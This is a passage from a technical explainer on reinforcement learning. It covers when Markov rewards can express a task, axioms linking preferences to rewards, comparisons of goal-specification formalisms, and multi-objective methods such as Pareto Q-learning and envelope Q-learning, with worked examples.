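If JC and CJ were both worth more than JJ and CC, the left side would be larger than the right. So no reward can rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones, whatever the discount factor. For example, the owner might give a reward of 1 for jazz in the morning and 1 for classical music in the evening. JC then has the highest value of the four, but CJ, which is just as acceptable, has the lowest. The proof works for any two states whose transitions don't depend on the action. If the rewards also depend on the next state, their averages replace the $R$ terms.

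Abel and colleagues report that no reward expresses the task under any other transitions either. This follows from the policy improvement theorem, a standard result about MDPs, which implies that a policy that is not optimal can always be improved by changing its action in a single state. Changing one action in JC or CJ gives JJ or CC. If JC and CJ both beat JJ and CC, no single change improves either of them, so both must be optimal. Jazz and classical music are then both optimal in the morning and both optimal in the evening, so every combination is optimal, including JJ and CC, which contradicts the assumption that JC and CJ beat them.

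If every policy visits every state, the same reasoning shows that a reward can make a set of policies exactly the optimal ones when, and only when, the set contains every policy that chooses from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state, and no others. A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others then makes exactly those policies optimal. "Always walk in the same direction", another of Abel and colleagues' inexpressible tasks, can't be defined by such lists. They would have to allow both north and east in every square, which would let the agent change direction along the way.

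Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, confirm that a Markov reward can make any one deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. But writing down that reward requires knowing the right action in every state, and a designer who knew that would have little need for a learning agent.

Abel and colleagues also give a different kind of counterexample, in which the task prescribes an action in a state that the agent never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state have the same value from the start under any reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude any preference between two such policies by assumption, because both always lead to the same outcomes. The assumption is reasonable if the designer knows the environment, but a designer who is not sure that the state is unreachable has good reason to care what the agent would do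 there.

### Finding a reward when one exists

The café proof worked because a policy's value is linear in the rewards. The value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Each requirement that one policy be better than another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy all these inequalities or shows that none exist.

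When a task is given as a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm by Abel and colleagues compares each acceptable policy only with the unacceptable ones that differ from some acceptable policy in a single state. By the policy improvement theorem, if every acceptable policy has a higher value than these, it also has a higher value than all other unacceptable policies. In the earlier problem with 20 states and 2 actions, only 20 policies differ from a given acceptable policy in a single state, out of about a million in total.

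The algorithms run in polynomial time, which normally means they remain practical as problems grow. However, problem size includes the designer's list of policies or comparisons, so a full ranking of a million policies is already an input with a million entries. The polynomial running time also requires that rewards can take any numerical value. If the designer may use only a fixed set of rewards, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

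A task may also have a reward that works in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. In Abel and colleagues' example, action 1 keeps the agent in its current state in the first environment and moves it to the other state in the second, while action 2 does the reverse. The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In the first environment, this takes the agent to state 1 and keeps it there, so state 1 needs the higher reward. In the second, the agent ends up in state 2 instead, so state 2 needs the higher reward. The conflict arises because rewards in this example depend only on the state. If they can also depend on the action, rewarding the two prescribed actions works in both environments. Abel and colleagues only suspect that similar cases exist for rewards on actions.

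*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* tests how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. Most of the environments had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the tasks, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This is because if two optimal policies differ in more than one state, policies that mix their choices are also optimal. Two policies can therefore be the only optimal ones only if they differ in exactly one state. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, and each differs in exactly one state from 8 of the other 80, so a pair drawn uniformly at random qualifies one time in ten. The looser definition, which allows acceptable policies to differ in value, made more tasks expressible. These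 results show that inexpressible tasks do not require contrived environments. But people do not choose their goals by drawing policies at random, so the experiment gives little evidence about how often a real goal has no reward.

In a second experiment, a Q-learning agent moved around the grid with the flag and the fire, slipping sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they chose the safe action, which was at right angles to the direction they needed to go, and relied on slips to make progress. With the reward that the algorithm had computed, the agent soon matched one of these policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, it fell slightly short of a match, on average over 50 runs. The usual reward sets a different goal, so this result does not make it worse, and Abel and colleagues acknowledge that the computed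 reward contains a great deal of knowledge about the answer.

### From preferences to rewards

Another approach is to ask which preferences have a reward at all. It starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of modern expected utility theory. The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which here are probability distributions over histories. It has four axioms:

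- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a mixture of A and C is at least as good as the same mixture of B and C.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

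Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ on histories such that the preferred of two lotteries is always the one with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

These axioms already guarantee rewards of a sort. Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward for a step can be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. These amounts add up to the utility of the whole history, but each may depend on everything that came before. To obtain a Markov reward, they add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let $t\cdot A$ mean that transition $t$ happens first and lottery $A$ follows. For each transition there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

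$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,A$$

where $\sim$ means that the agent is indifferent. The axiom has this awkward form because preferences can only compare lotteries. In terms of utility, it becomes much simpler:

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

Putting the same transition in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by $\gamma(t)$, whatever the futures are. Now let $B$ be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and let $r(t)$ be the utility of the transition on its own. Then

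$$u(t\cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

which has the form of Bellman's recursion. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if such a reward and discount exist.

In the theorem, the discount factor $\gamma(t)$ can vary with the transition $t$. An ordinary discounted MDP is the special case in which $\gamma(t)$ is a constant below 1. If $\gamma(t)$ is 1 everywhere, rewards add up without discounting. A transition with a discount of 0 ends an episode.

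The café owner's preferences break the fifth axiom. If the morning music was jazz, the owner prefers classical in the evening, and if it was classical, the owner prefers jazz. The axiom doesn't allow this because $\gamma(t)$ cannot be negative, so no first step can reverse the order of two futures. The preferences are still rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, because they can be represented by a utility of 1 for each day whose morning and evening music differ, and so satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

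Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had already derived a similar recursion from preferences over "prospects". A prospect is a starting state together with a policy for everything that follows. Pitis uses a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and adds three of his own. If two policies produce the same process from a state, the agent must be indifferent between them. The agent must rank its plans for the future the same way just before an action as just after it, which is called dynamic consistency. Finally, following a policy for $n$ steps before switching to another must approach the utility of following it forever as $n$ grows. The result is

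$$U(s, a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s',\Pi)\big]$$

where $a\Pi$ means taking action $a$ and then following policy $\Pi$. The proof compares the agent's utilities before and after the action. Dynamic consistency means that both represent the same ranking, so they can differ only in their zero and their unit. The shift in the zero is the reward, and the change of unit is the discount.

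Here the discount $\Gamma$ can exceed 1 for some actions, as long as rewards far enough in the future are still discounted. Earlier theorists capped it at 1 because endlessly repeating a step with a discount above 1 would produce unbounded utilities. Pitis replies that an agent need not assign a utility to impossible sequences, just as a chess player need not evaluate playing the same pawn move forever.

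A simplified version of Pitis's main example shows why one fixed discount may not be enough. A walker on a cliff can stay on her current path or descend, from the high path to the middle one and then to the low one, but she cannot climb back up. Walking on the low path forever is worth 100 to her. Her other utilities are:

| Current path | Stay forever | Descend to the low path at once | Stay one step, then descend |
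|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Middle | 0 | 80 | 72 |

No single discount factor fits both the high path and the middle path. On the high path, the recursion requires $50 = R + 50\,\Gamma$ and $60 = R + 70\,\Gamma$, so staying has a discount of 0.5 and a reward of 25. On the middle path, it requires $0 = R + 0\,\Gamma$ and $72 = R + 80\,\Gamma$, so the discount is 0.9 and the reward is 0.

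An ordinary MDP can still find her best policy. Pitis proves that, for any fixed $\gamma$ below 1, exactly one reward function gives every state-action pair its true utility, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward is $60 - 0.9 \times 70 = -3$ for staying on the high path and $72 - 0.9 \times 80 = 0$ for staying on the middle one. Staying forever is then worth −30 on the high path and 0 on the middle path, although she prefers the high path, with utilities of 50 and 0 respectively. This doesn't harm an agent that finds the optimal policy, but one choosing between two suboptimal policies may choose the worse one. Recent work also varies the discount in practice, and *AdaGamma* (2026) lets it depend on the state.

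### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate require a reward to reproduce the designer's whole ranking of policies, because learning algorithms seldom find the best policy in a complex environment. They find that Markov rewards fail to meet this standard for most tasks in three broad classes.

In the first class of tasks, the designer ranks policies by combining several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce this ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does. Suppose there is one state and two actions, each serving a different objective, and the designer ranks policies by the lower of their scores on the two objectives. Always taking the same action leaves the other objective at zero, while tossing a coin at every step serves both equally and ranks higher. But under any single reward, the value of tossing the coin is the average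 of the values of the two constant policies, so it cannot be higher than both.

Economists would make an agent more cautious by applying a concave function, such as the logarithm, to its return. Skalse and Abate show that changing the reward cannot have the same effect. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order and $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Therefore, except in trivial cases, the logarithm of a return is not the return of any Markov reward.

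They leave open whether the theorem needs this exact condition on $\gamma$, but it does need some condition. With $\gamma = 0.1$, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 rank all trajectories in the same order as rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5, because the first difference between two sequences always outweighs everything after it. But multiplying one set of returns by a constant and adding another constant cannot produce the other set. The theorem also covers sequences that a particular environment may rule out. In a tree-shaped environment, each state identifies the path that led to it, so a suitable reward can transform the return in any way.

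Skalse and Abate call the third class modal tasks, because they concern what the agent could do rather than what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start". Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching a room behind a door but loses 2 if it enters a place it cannot leave. The robot should go in if the door opens from both sides and stay out if it opens only from the outside. An ordinary reward can rank policies correctly for each building, but no single reward does so for both. The designer would have to work out in advance which states allow a return, and Skalse and Abate object that reinforcement learning is supposed to work in unknown environments. They also argue that modal instructions can make an agent safer when its training simulation differs from the real world.

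### Comparing the alternatives

Researchers have proposed many other ways to specify goals. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 of these formalisms in all 289 ordered pairs. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The policies may choose actions randomly, but the probabilities depend only on the current state. The table lists some of the main formalisms and, for each, a ranking it cannot produce.

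| Formalism | Ranks policies by | Cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov rewards | Expected discounted return | The exclusive-or ranking |
| Reward machines | Expected discounted return, with rewards that can use a finite memory | Some goals for which a tiny change in the policy causes a jump in value |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a logical formula is true of the trajectory | A strict ranking of three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
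| Limit-average reward | Long-run average reward per step | Differences that affect only the beginning |
| Functions of trajectories | Expected value of any score for the whole trajectory | Indifference above a threshold probability |
| Functions of policies | Any number assigned to each policy | Some rankings with strict priorities |

The probability of satisfying the formula "eventually reach the flag" can jump. A robot that leaves its starting square with a tiny probability at each step will eventually reach a flag next to it with probability 1, but if the chance of leaving is exactly zero, that probability drops to 0. Under discounted rewards, the value falls smoothly towards that of staying put as the chance of leaving approaches zero.

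Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, and functions of trajectories can express everything that reward machines can. Many other pairs of formalisms cannot be ordered this way. Limit-average rewards, linear temporal logic, reward machines, regularised reinforcement learning and non-linear functions of a policy's expected return can each express some ranking that the other four cannot. Regularised reinforcement learning adds a term for the policy's own action probabilities, for example to encourage randomness. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) extends the axiomatic approach to policies of this kind.

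A single Markov reward is enough to match any function of trajectories if the designer applies a non-linear function to each trajectory's return before averaging, rather than after. Subramani and colleagues prove this by choosing the rewards so that every trajectory has a different return. For instance, if there are at most nine possible transitions, the designer can number them from 1, use each number as the reward for that transition, and discount by 0.1. The digits of the return then list the transitions in order, and the function can assign any score to each return. The return therefore contains all the information about the trajectory, but in a form that is useless for learning.

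If the designer instead averages several returns and then combines the averages, the objective can express any function of the policy's distribution over trajectories. The proof uses a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, or 800 rewards in the problem with 20 states and 2 actions. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are impractical to optimise in general, though they did not study the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability.

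### Does a richer state solve the problem?

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that many of these counterexamples depend on a poor choice of state. This is true of the café, where the program can earn 1 for a contrast if the evening state also records the morning's music. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others resolved the exclusive-or case in 2022 with a simple construction of a new state.

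However, the new reward expresses a slightly different task. The program may now play jazz first on Monday and classical music first on Tuesday, which none of its four original policies allowed. That is fine for an owner who only wants contrast within each day, but an owner who wants the same order every day, whichever it is, needs a program with a longer memory.

The designer can also keep the memory and send the program only the rewards. Bowling and colleagues explicitly allow the designer to observe more than the program does. But a program that sees only the time of day would sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0 for the same evening music, and nothing it observes would explain the difference. The reward is not Markov for the program's state, so the usual convergence proofs for Q-learning do not apply.

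With unlimited memory, a reward can express any preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, because the reward at each step can equal the change in utility. A richer state therefore solves the problem when preferences violate only the fifth axiom, but not when they violate any of the first four.

For example, suppose a courier company wants each parcel to have at least a one-half probability of arriving on time and cares about nothing else. It is indifferent between probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 but prefers both to 0.4. If on-time and late deliveries have utilities $x$ and $y$, indifference between 0.6 and 0.8 requires $0.6x + 0.4y = 0.8x + 0.2y$, so $x = y$. But then 0.4 is just as good as the other two. As with the median score earlier, recording more of the past does not help, because a parcel's history does not show how likely it was to arrive on time. Bowling and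 colleagues show that goals that constrain an expected total can also violate independence. They conclude that such goals fall outside their definition of a goal, but a critic could equally conclude that the definition is too narrow.

Giving the reward function memory does not solve the robot's problem with the door either. A robot that enters the room and stays there has the same history whether or not it could have left, so a reward based on that history cannot encourage entering the room in one building but not in the other. The designer would have to give the reward function a model of the building as well as a record of what the robot did.

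## Several objectives at once

A dam operator wants to generate electricity, supply farmers with water and prevent floods. Storing water for the irrigation season raises the risk of a flood, so no policy is best for all three purposes. Engineers usually give each effect a reward or a penalty, train an agent on the total, and change the numbers if they dislike its behaviour. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call this a "semi-blind manual process". Engineers try only a few of the possible trade-offs this way, and they have to guess at preferences that, for a reservoir, a government should settle. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the objectives separate for longer.

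### One value per objective

A multi-objective Markov decision process has the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor as an ordinary MDP, but its reward $\mathbf{r}$ is a vector with one number for each objective. The value of a policy is therefore a vector too. Expectations and sums work on each component separately, so for a fixed policy that picks one action per state, the Bellman equation still holds:

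$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi}(s) = \mathbf{r}(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,\pi(s))\,\mathbf{V}^{\pi}(s')$$

Suppose the worker from the first section also cares about free time. The unskilled job pays 1 per step and leaves 1 unit of free time, the skilled job pays 2 and leaves half a unit, and the training step gives neither. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the unskilled job is worth (10, 10) in pay and free time. The skilled job is worth (20, 5), so training immediately is worth 0.9 times that, or (18, 4.5).

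The optimality equation takes a maximum over actions, but neither (10, 10) nor (18, 4.5) is the larger vector. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. Here it includes both of the worker's policies and every policy of working for some number of steps before training. Waiting one step gives (17.2, 5.05), and each further step of delay gives up some more wages for more free time. The worker therefore has infinitely many candidate policies, rather than the single best policy that existed when only wages counted.

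To choose between them, the worker needs a utility function $u$, which turns a value vector into a single number. A coverage set is a set of policies that includes a best one for every utility function the user might have. If all we know is that more of each objective is better, the coverage set must represent the whole Pareto front. If the utility is a weighted sum, a much smaller convex coverage set is enough. Two policies suffice for the worker, because the values of all the delayed plans lie on the straight line between (10, 10) and (18, 4.5), and a point on that line never has a higher weighted sum than both ends. Training at once is best if wages have more than about 41% of the weight, and never training is best if they have less.

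Hayes and colleagues note that a finite convex coverage set always exists when there are finitely many states and actions, whereas the Pareto front is often infinite. They also relate weighted objectives to problems in which the agent cannot observe the state. The weights behave like beliefs about which objective is the "true" one, except that no observation ever reveals which one it is. Many theorems and algorithms for hidden states therefore also apply to weighted objectives.

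If the weights on the objectives are known in advance, the designer can use them to sum each reward vector into a single reward, which gives an ordinary MDP. This is called linear scalarisation, and the Bellman equations and the methods built on them still apply. However, some reasonable preferences cannot be expressed as weighted sums.

### What a weighted sum cannot choose

Suppose an agent chooses once among three outcomes, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. None of them dominates another. If the first objective has weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the outcomes score $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. One of the first two scores is always at least 0.5, so the third outcome never wins. But if the user multiplies the objectives, the scores are 0, 0 and 0.16, and the third outcome is best. Multiplying makes sense when either objective is worthless without the other, as with a drug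 that has to be both effective and tolerable.

Now let the agent flip a coin between the first two outcomes. On average it gets (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives and has a product of 0.25. Yet every single flip ends in (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the product is 0 every time. Whether the coin flip is the best option or among the worst depends on when the user applies the utility function to the return $\mathbf{G}$:

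$$\text{utility of the expected return: } u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big) \qquad\quad \text{expected utility of the return: } \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big]$$

The literature calls the first criterion scalarised expected returns (SER) and the second expected scalarised returns (ESR). The two are equal when the utility function is a weighted sum. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. If her employer lets early days make up for late ones, she should judge a route by its average, as SER does. If her employer fines her each time she is late, every journey counts separately, and she should use ESR. ESR also suits a patient who will undergo a treatment once, because the patient has to care about the expected utility of a single outcome.

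Under the first criterion, random choice removes much of the problem with weighted sums. The outcome (0.4, 0.4) lies in a dent in the Pareto front, below the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Choosing randomly between those two endpoints can give an average outcome anywhere on that line, depending on the odds. Hayes and colleagues report a 2009 result that random mixtures of the policies in a convex coverage set are enough to construct a Pareto front. Weighted sums can therefore find all the policies needed for the mixtures, although they do not determine the probabilities. This is little help where random choice is unacceptable. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a dam, which should not be run on a policy that might flood the town below, however good the policy's other outcomes are.

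### Where the recursion fails

The two criteria also damage the Bellman optimality equation in different ways.

Under expected utility, the best action can depend on what the agent has already received. Suppose the agent is in a state where it can collect either (0, 1) or (0.4, 0.4) and then stop. If it has collected nothing so far, the second option is better, with a product of 0.16 against 0. If it already has (1, 0), the first option is better, because it brings the total to (1, 1), with a product of 1, while the second gives (1.4, 0.4), with a product of 0.56. No optimality equation on the original state can give the right answer in both cases. As with the running maximum, adding the accumulated rewards to the state makes the recursion valid again, but the agent now has to track one number per objective. With 11 possible levels for each of three objectives, every original state becomes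 1,331 states.

For the utility of the expected return, memory is not enough. Suppose the agent receives (1, 0) half the time, with nothing to decide, and otherwise faces the same choice between (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Evaluated from the start, a plan to take (0, 1) has an average return of (0.5, 0.5) and a product of 0.25, while a plan to take (0.4, 0.4) has an average return of (0.7, 0.2) and a product of 0.14. Yet an agent that reaches the choice and evaluates the rest of the task afresh will prefer (0.4, 0.4). The same inconsistency arose with the median score.

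### Deep Sea Treasure

The best-known benchmark for these problems is Deep Sea Treasure, which Peter Vamplew and others designed. A submarine starts at the top left corner of a grid and moves one square at a time. The sea floor slopes down to the right, and ten treasures lie on it, with the larger ones further away. An episode ends when the submarine reaches a treasure. The two objectives are to collect as much treasure and to take as few steps as possible. In the original version, the shortest routes are:

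| Treasure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |

All ten routes are on the Pareto front, because each larger treasure takes longer to reach. If a weighted sum subtracts $c$ units of treasure per step, the farthest treasure is worth $124 - 19c$ and the nearest $1 - c$. The farthest is best when $c$ is below about 6.83, and the nearest is best when $c$ is above it. When the two are equal, both are worth about −5.8, while the best of the other eight is worth only −18.5. So whatever weights a designer chooses, the submarine will go to either the nearest treasure or the farthest.

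A submarine with enough air for ten steps should fetch the treasure worth 16. If it instead chose at random, going for the 124 with probability 4/9 and the 1 otherwise, it would collect more on average, about 55.7 per trip in an average of nine steps. But the 124 takes 19 steps, so the submarine would run out of air on about four trips in nine.

Non-linear scalarisation can select a compromise between objectives. The Chebyshev function scores each policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point on any objective. For the three outcomes above, with (1, 1) as the ideal and equal weights, the largest shortfall is 1 for each of the two extremes and 0.6 for the compromise, so the compromise scores best. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, built this function into Q-learning and found a more diverse set of policies on non-convex Pareto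 fronts than weighted sums did. However, an agent that applies the function to its value estimates in each state still ignores the rewards it has already collected. The usual convergence proof does not cover such a method, even where the method works well.

### Learning many policies together

If nobody knows the utility function during training, the agent can learn a whole set of policies. Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, developed Pareto Q-learning, in which each state and action has a set of value vectors. When transitions are deterministic, the Bellman optimality equation becomes an equation between sets:

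$$\mathcal{Q}(s,a) = \Big\{\, \mathbf{r}(s,a) + \gamma \mathbf{v} \;:\; \mathbf{v} \in \mathrm{ND}\Big(\textstyle\bigcup_{a'} \mathcal{Q}(s',a')\Big) \Big\}$$

Here ND replaces the maximum and discards every vector that another one dominates. In Deep Sea Treasure, the sets grow backwards from the treasures until the starting square has all ten vectors. The recursion still works, but the sets can become very large. If an action may lead to either of two states with ten vectors each, the agent can combine any plan for one with any plan for the other, which gives up to 100 combinations.

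Envelope Q-learning avoids storing sets by restricting itself to weighted sums. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, train one neural network for all possible weights. The algorithm has five steps:

1. The network receives a state $s$ and a weight vector $\omega$, and outputs a value vector $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\omega)$ for every action.
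2. The agent acts in the environment and stores each transition together with its reward vector.
3. For training, the algorithm draws stored transitions and pairs them with random weights. The weights affect neither the transition nor the reward vector, so it can reuse one transition with many weights.
4. In the next state $s'$, it looks for the vector with the highest weighted sum under $\omega$. The search covers all actions and also the vectors that the network outputs for other weights $\omega'$.
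5. It adds the reward vector to $\gamma$ times the vector it has found, and moves the network's output for $s$, $a$ and $\omega$ towards the total.

The training target is therefore

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s',a^*,\omega^*), \qquad (a^*,\omega^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,\omega'}\ \omega^{\top}\mathbf{Q}(s',a',\omega')$$

The fourth step is new. Suppose $\omega = (0.7, 0.3)$ and the network's best vector for these weights in the next state is (0.4, 0.4), with a weighted sum of 0.4. While training on the weights (0.9, 0.1), however, the network has already learned a way to get (1, 0) from that state. An earlier method that searches only over actions would use (0.4, 0.4). The envelope update also searches over what the network has learned for other weights, so it uses (1, 0), which scores 0.7 under the current weights. If the reward vector is (0, 0.1) and the discount factor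 is 0.9, the target is (0.9, 0.1).

Yang and colleagues prove that the exact update shrinks errors by a factor of $\gamma$ with each application, as the ordinary Bellman update does. They measure the error by its effect on the weighted sum, so the solution need not be a unique vector. With equal weights, for example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good solutions. In practice, searching over all possible weights is infeasible, so training uses a sample of them. The training loss also shifts gradually from comparing whole vectors, which keeps the estimates close to returns the agent could obtain, to comparing only weighted sums, which moves the estimates towards higher utility.

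Yang and colleagues report that the method clearly outperformed its competitors on a fruit-collecting task, a dialogue system, Deep Sea Treasure and Super Mario Bros. In Super Mario with random preferences, they report an average improvement by a factor of two. The trained agent could also infer a new user's weights from a few trial runs with scalar rewards. But the method is still restricted to weighted sums, so even a perfect solution on the original Deep Sea Treasure map would contain only the nearest and farthest treasures.

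Another approach, decomposition, splits the problem into single-objective problems. Ropke (2026) uses it to extend established single-objective methods to learning the Pareto front. A single-objective problem with a constraint can find solutions that weighted sums miss. For example, the most treasure obtainable is 16 within ten steps and 50 within fifteen, and no weighted sum selects either.

### Successor features and the timing of utility

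Research on transfer between tasks arrived at nearly the same mathematics. It assumes that the reward for each task is a weighted sum of features $\phi(s,a)$, such as the distance a robot travels or the energy it uses. The successor features of a policy are the expected discounted totals of these features:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi_t \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a;\ \pi\Big] \qquad\quad Q^{\pi}_{w}(s,a) = w^{\top}\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$$

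When the task changes, the agent changes only the weights $w$ and can immediately compute the value of each old policy on the new task, though perhaps none of them is optimal for it. Mathematically, $\psi$ is the value vector of a multi-objective problem with linear utility. If each state has its own feature, equal to 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise, a weighted sum of the features can express any reward that depends only on the state.

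In the workshop paper *It's a matter of timescale* (August 2026), Mertens, Alegre and colleagues consider non-linear utility. A feature can be a non-linear function of a single step. In a car crash, for instance, the risk of injury rises faster than the force of the impact, so one violent collision is more dangerous than several gentle bumps with the same total force. Successor features can handle this case because the non-linear function is applied at each step, before the features are summed over time. In general, they cannot handle a non-linear function of the accumulated totals, because the method only takes a weighted sum of those totals.

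This gives a third point at which to apply the utility function. To compare the three, suppose the agent chooses between (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) at every step, forever, with a discount factor of 0.9, and utility is again the product.

| Policy | Product at each step, then discounted sum | Expected product of the totals | Product of the expected totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take (0.4, 0.4) | 1.6 | 16 | 16 |
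| Alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 24.9 | 24.9 |
| Flip a coin once, then always repeat that outcome | 0 | 0 | 25 |

A different row is best in each column. The second row also shows that, with several objectives, a deterministic policy with memory can dominate one that depends only on the current state, a point Hayes and colleagues take from work in 1982. Alternating gives totals of about (5.3, 4.7), while always compromising gives (4, 4).

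Mertens and colleagues argue that real problems often involve several of these timescales at once, and use toxic exposure as an example. A company assigns three workers to three tasks every day for a month. A worker's daily dose is the toxicity of the task (70, 25 or 10) multiplied by one minus the worker's skill (0.75, 0.6 or 0.2), plus random noise. One utility function penalises daily doses above about 25, and another penalises monthly totals above about 400. Both are smooth S-shaped curves that give each worker a score between 0 and 1, and the company adds the three scores.

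Mertens and colleagues trained four algorithms, each with three random seeds. The one that maximised daily utility mostly kept workers on the tasks that suited their skills. The one that maximised the expected utility of a month's total dose rotated the workers so that everyone's total ended up near 400, sometimes with too high a dose on a single day. The one that maximised the utility of the long-run average protected the two most skilled workers and gave the least skilled one far too high a dose. The fourth, an evolutionary search, maximised the product of all three utilities and sacrificed the least skilled worker even more often. They conclude that the company needs more staff or better protection, which might not be apparent from a single timescale.

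Judging from the published parameters, some of these differences probably come from the algorithms rather than the criteria. Ignoring noise, always giving the least skilled worker the most toxic task scores about 1.98 out of 3 on the monthly utility, and matching skill to toxicity scores 1.92. No rotation can bring all three workers below about 406, and at that level the score is only 1.40. Noise largely averages out over a month, so the two monthly criteria nearly agree for fixed schedules. The rotation that the second algorithm learned is therefore poor by its own criterion. The evolutionary search also seems to have missed a better schedule, since matching skill to toxicity has a combined score of about 11 and sacrificing the third worker has about 8. Mertens and colleagues present the experiment only as an illustrative proof of concept, and their basic point does not depend on it, because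 the criteria already disagree in the simpler table above.

### Is a single reward enough?

Both sides of the debate over whether intelligence needs more than one reward accept that agents face conflicting objectives. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) write in *Reward is enough* that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, as well as attitudes to risk. Their best argument is that an agent with a single goal in a rich environment has to learn the trade-offs for itself. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned to balance influence against territory and attack against defence in Go, although its only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of each game. A designer who had rewarded these things separately would have had to decide how much territory a unit of influence is worth, which AlphaZero could learn from its results.

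Silver and colleagues also say that multi-objective learning is a special case, so a solution to the general problem covers it. *Scalar reward is not enough* replies that the scalar is the special case, because it is a vector with one component. A method for vectors therefore also works for scalars, while the reverse is not true. This reply is mathematically correct, but it does not affect the AlphaZero example, where influence and territory matter only because they help to win.

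The reply is stronger when the goal can change. An agent that has seen only the sum of wages and free time cannot tell whether a reward of 2 was all wages or half free time. If the worker's priorities change, the agent has to learn again from new rewards. An agent that knows the vectors (10, 10) and (18, 4.5) can switch policy at once. *Scalar reward is not enough* also argues that separate objectives make an agent easier to correct. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a robot that has broken a vase. A scalar agent can report only that swerving would have reduced its value by 3.451. A multi-objective agent could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then say whether the robot had misjudged the risk or had the wrong priorities.

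The argument from safety is less decisive. To show that a simple reward can produce sophisticated abilities, Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for every round pebble it collects and learns to use tools, persuade people and found a company to get more of them. The reply compares this agent to the hypothetical paperclip maximiser, which consumes all the world's resources to make paperclips, and recommends rewards that also cover safety and ethics. But a second reward component protects only what the designer thought to include, and the designer could have included the same concern as a penalty in a scalar reward. A vector reward makes the trade-off visible and adjustable, but the designer still has to identify each objective.

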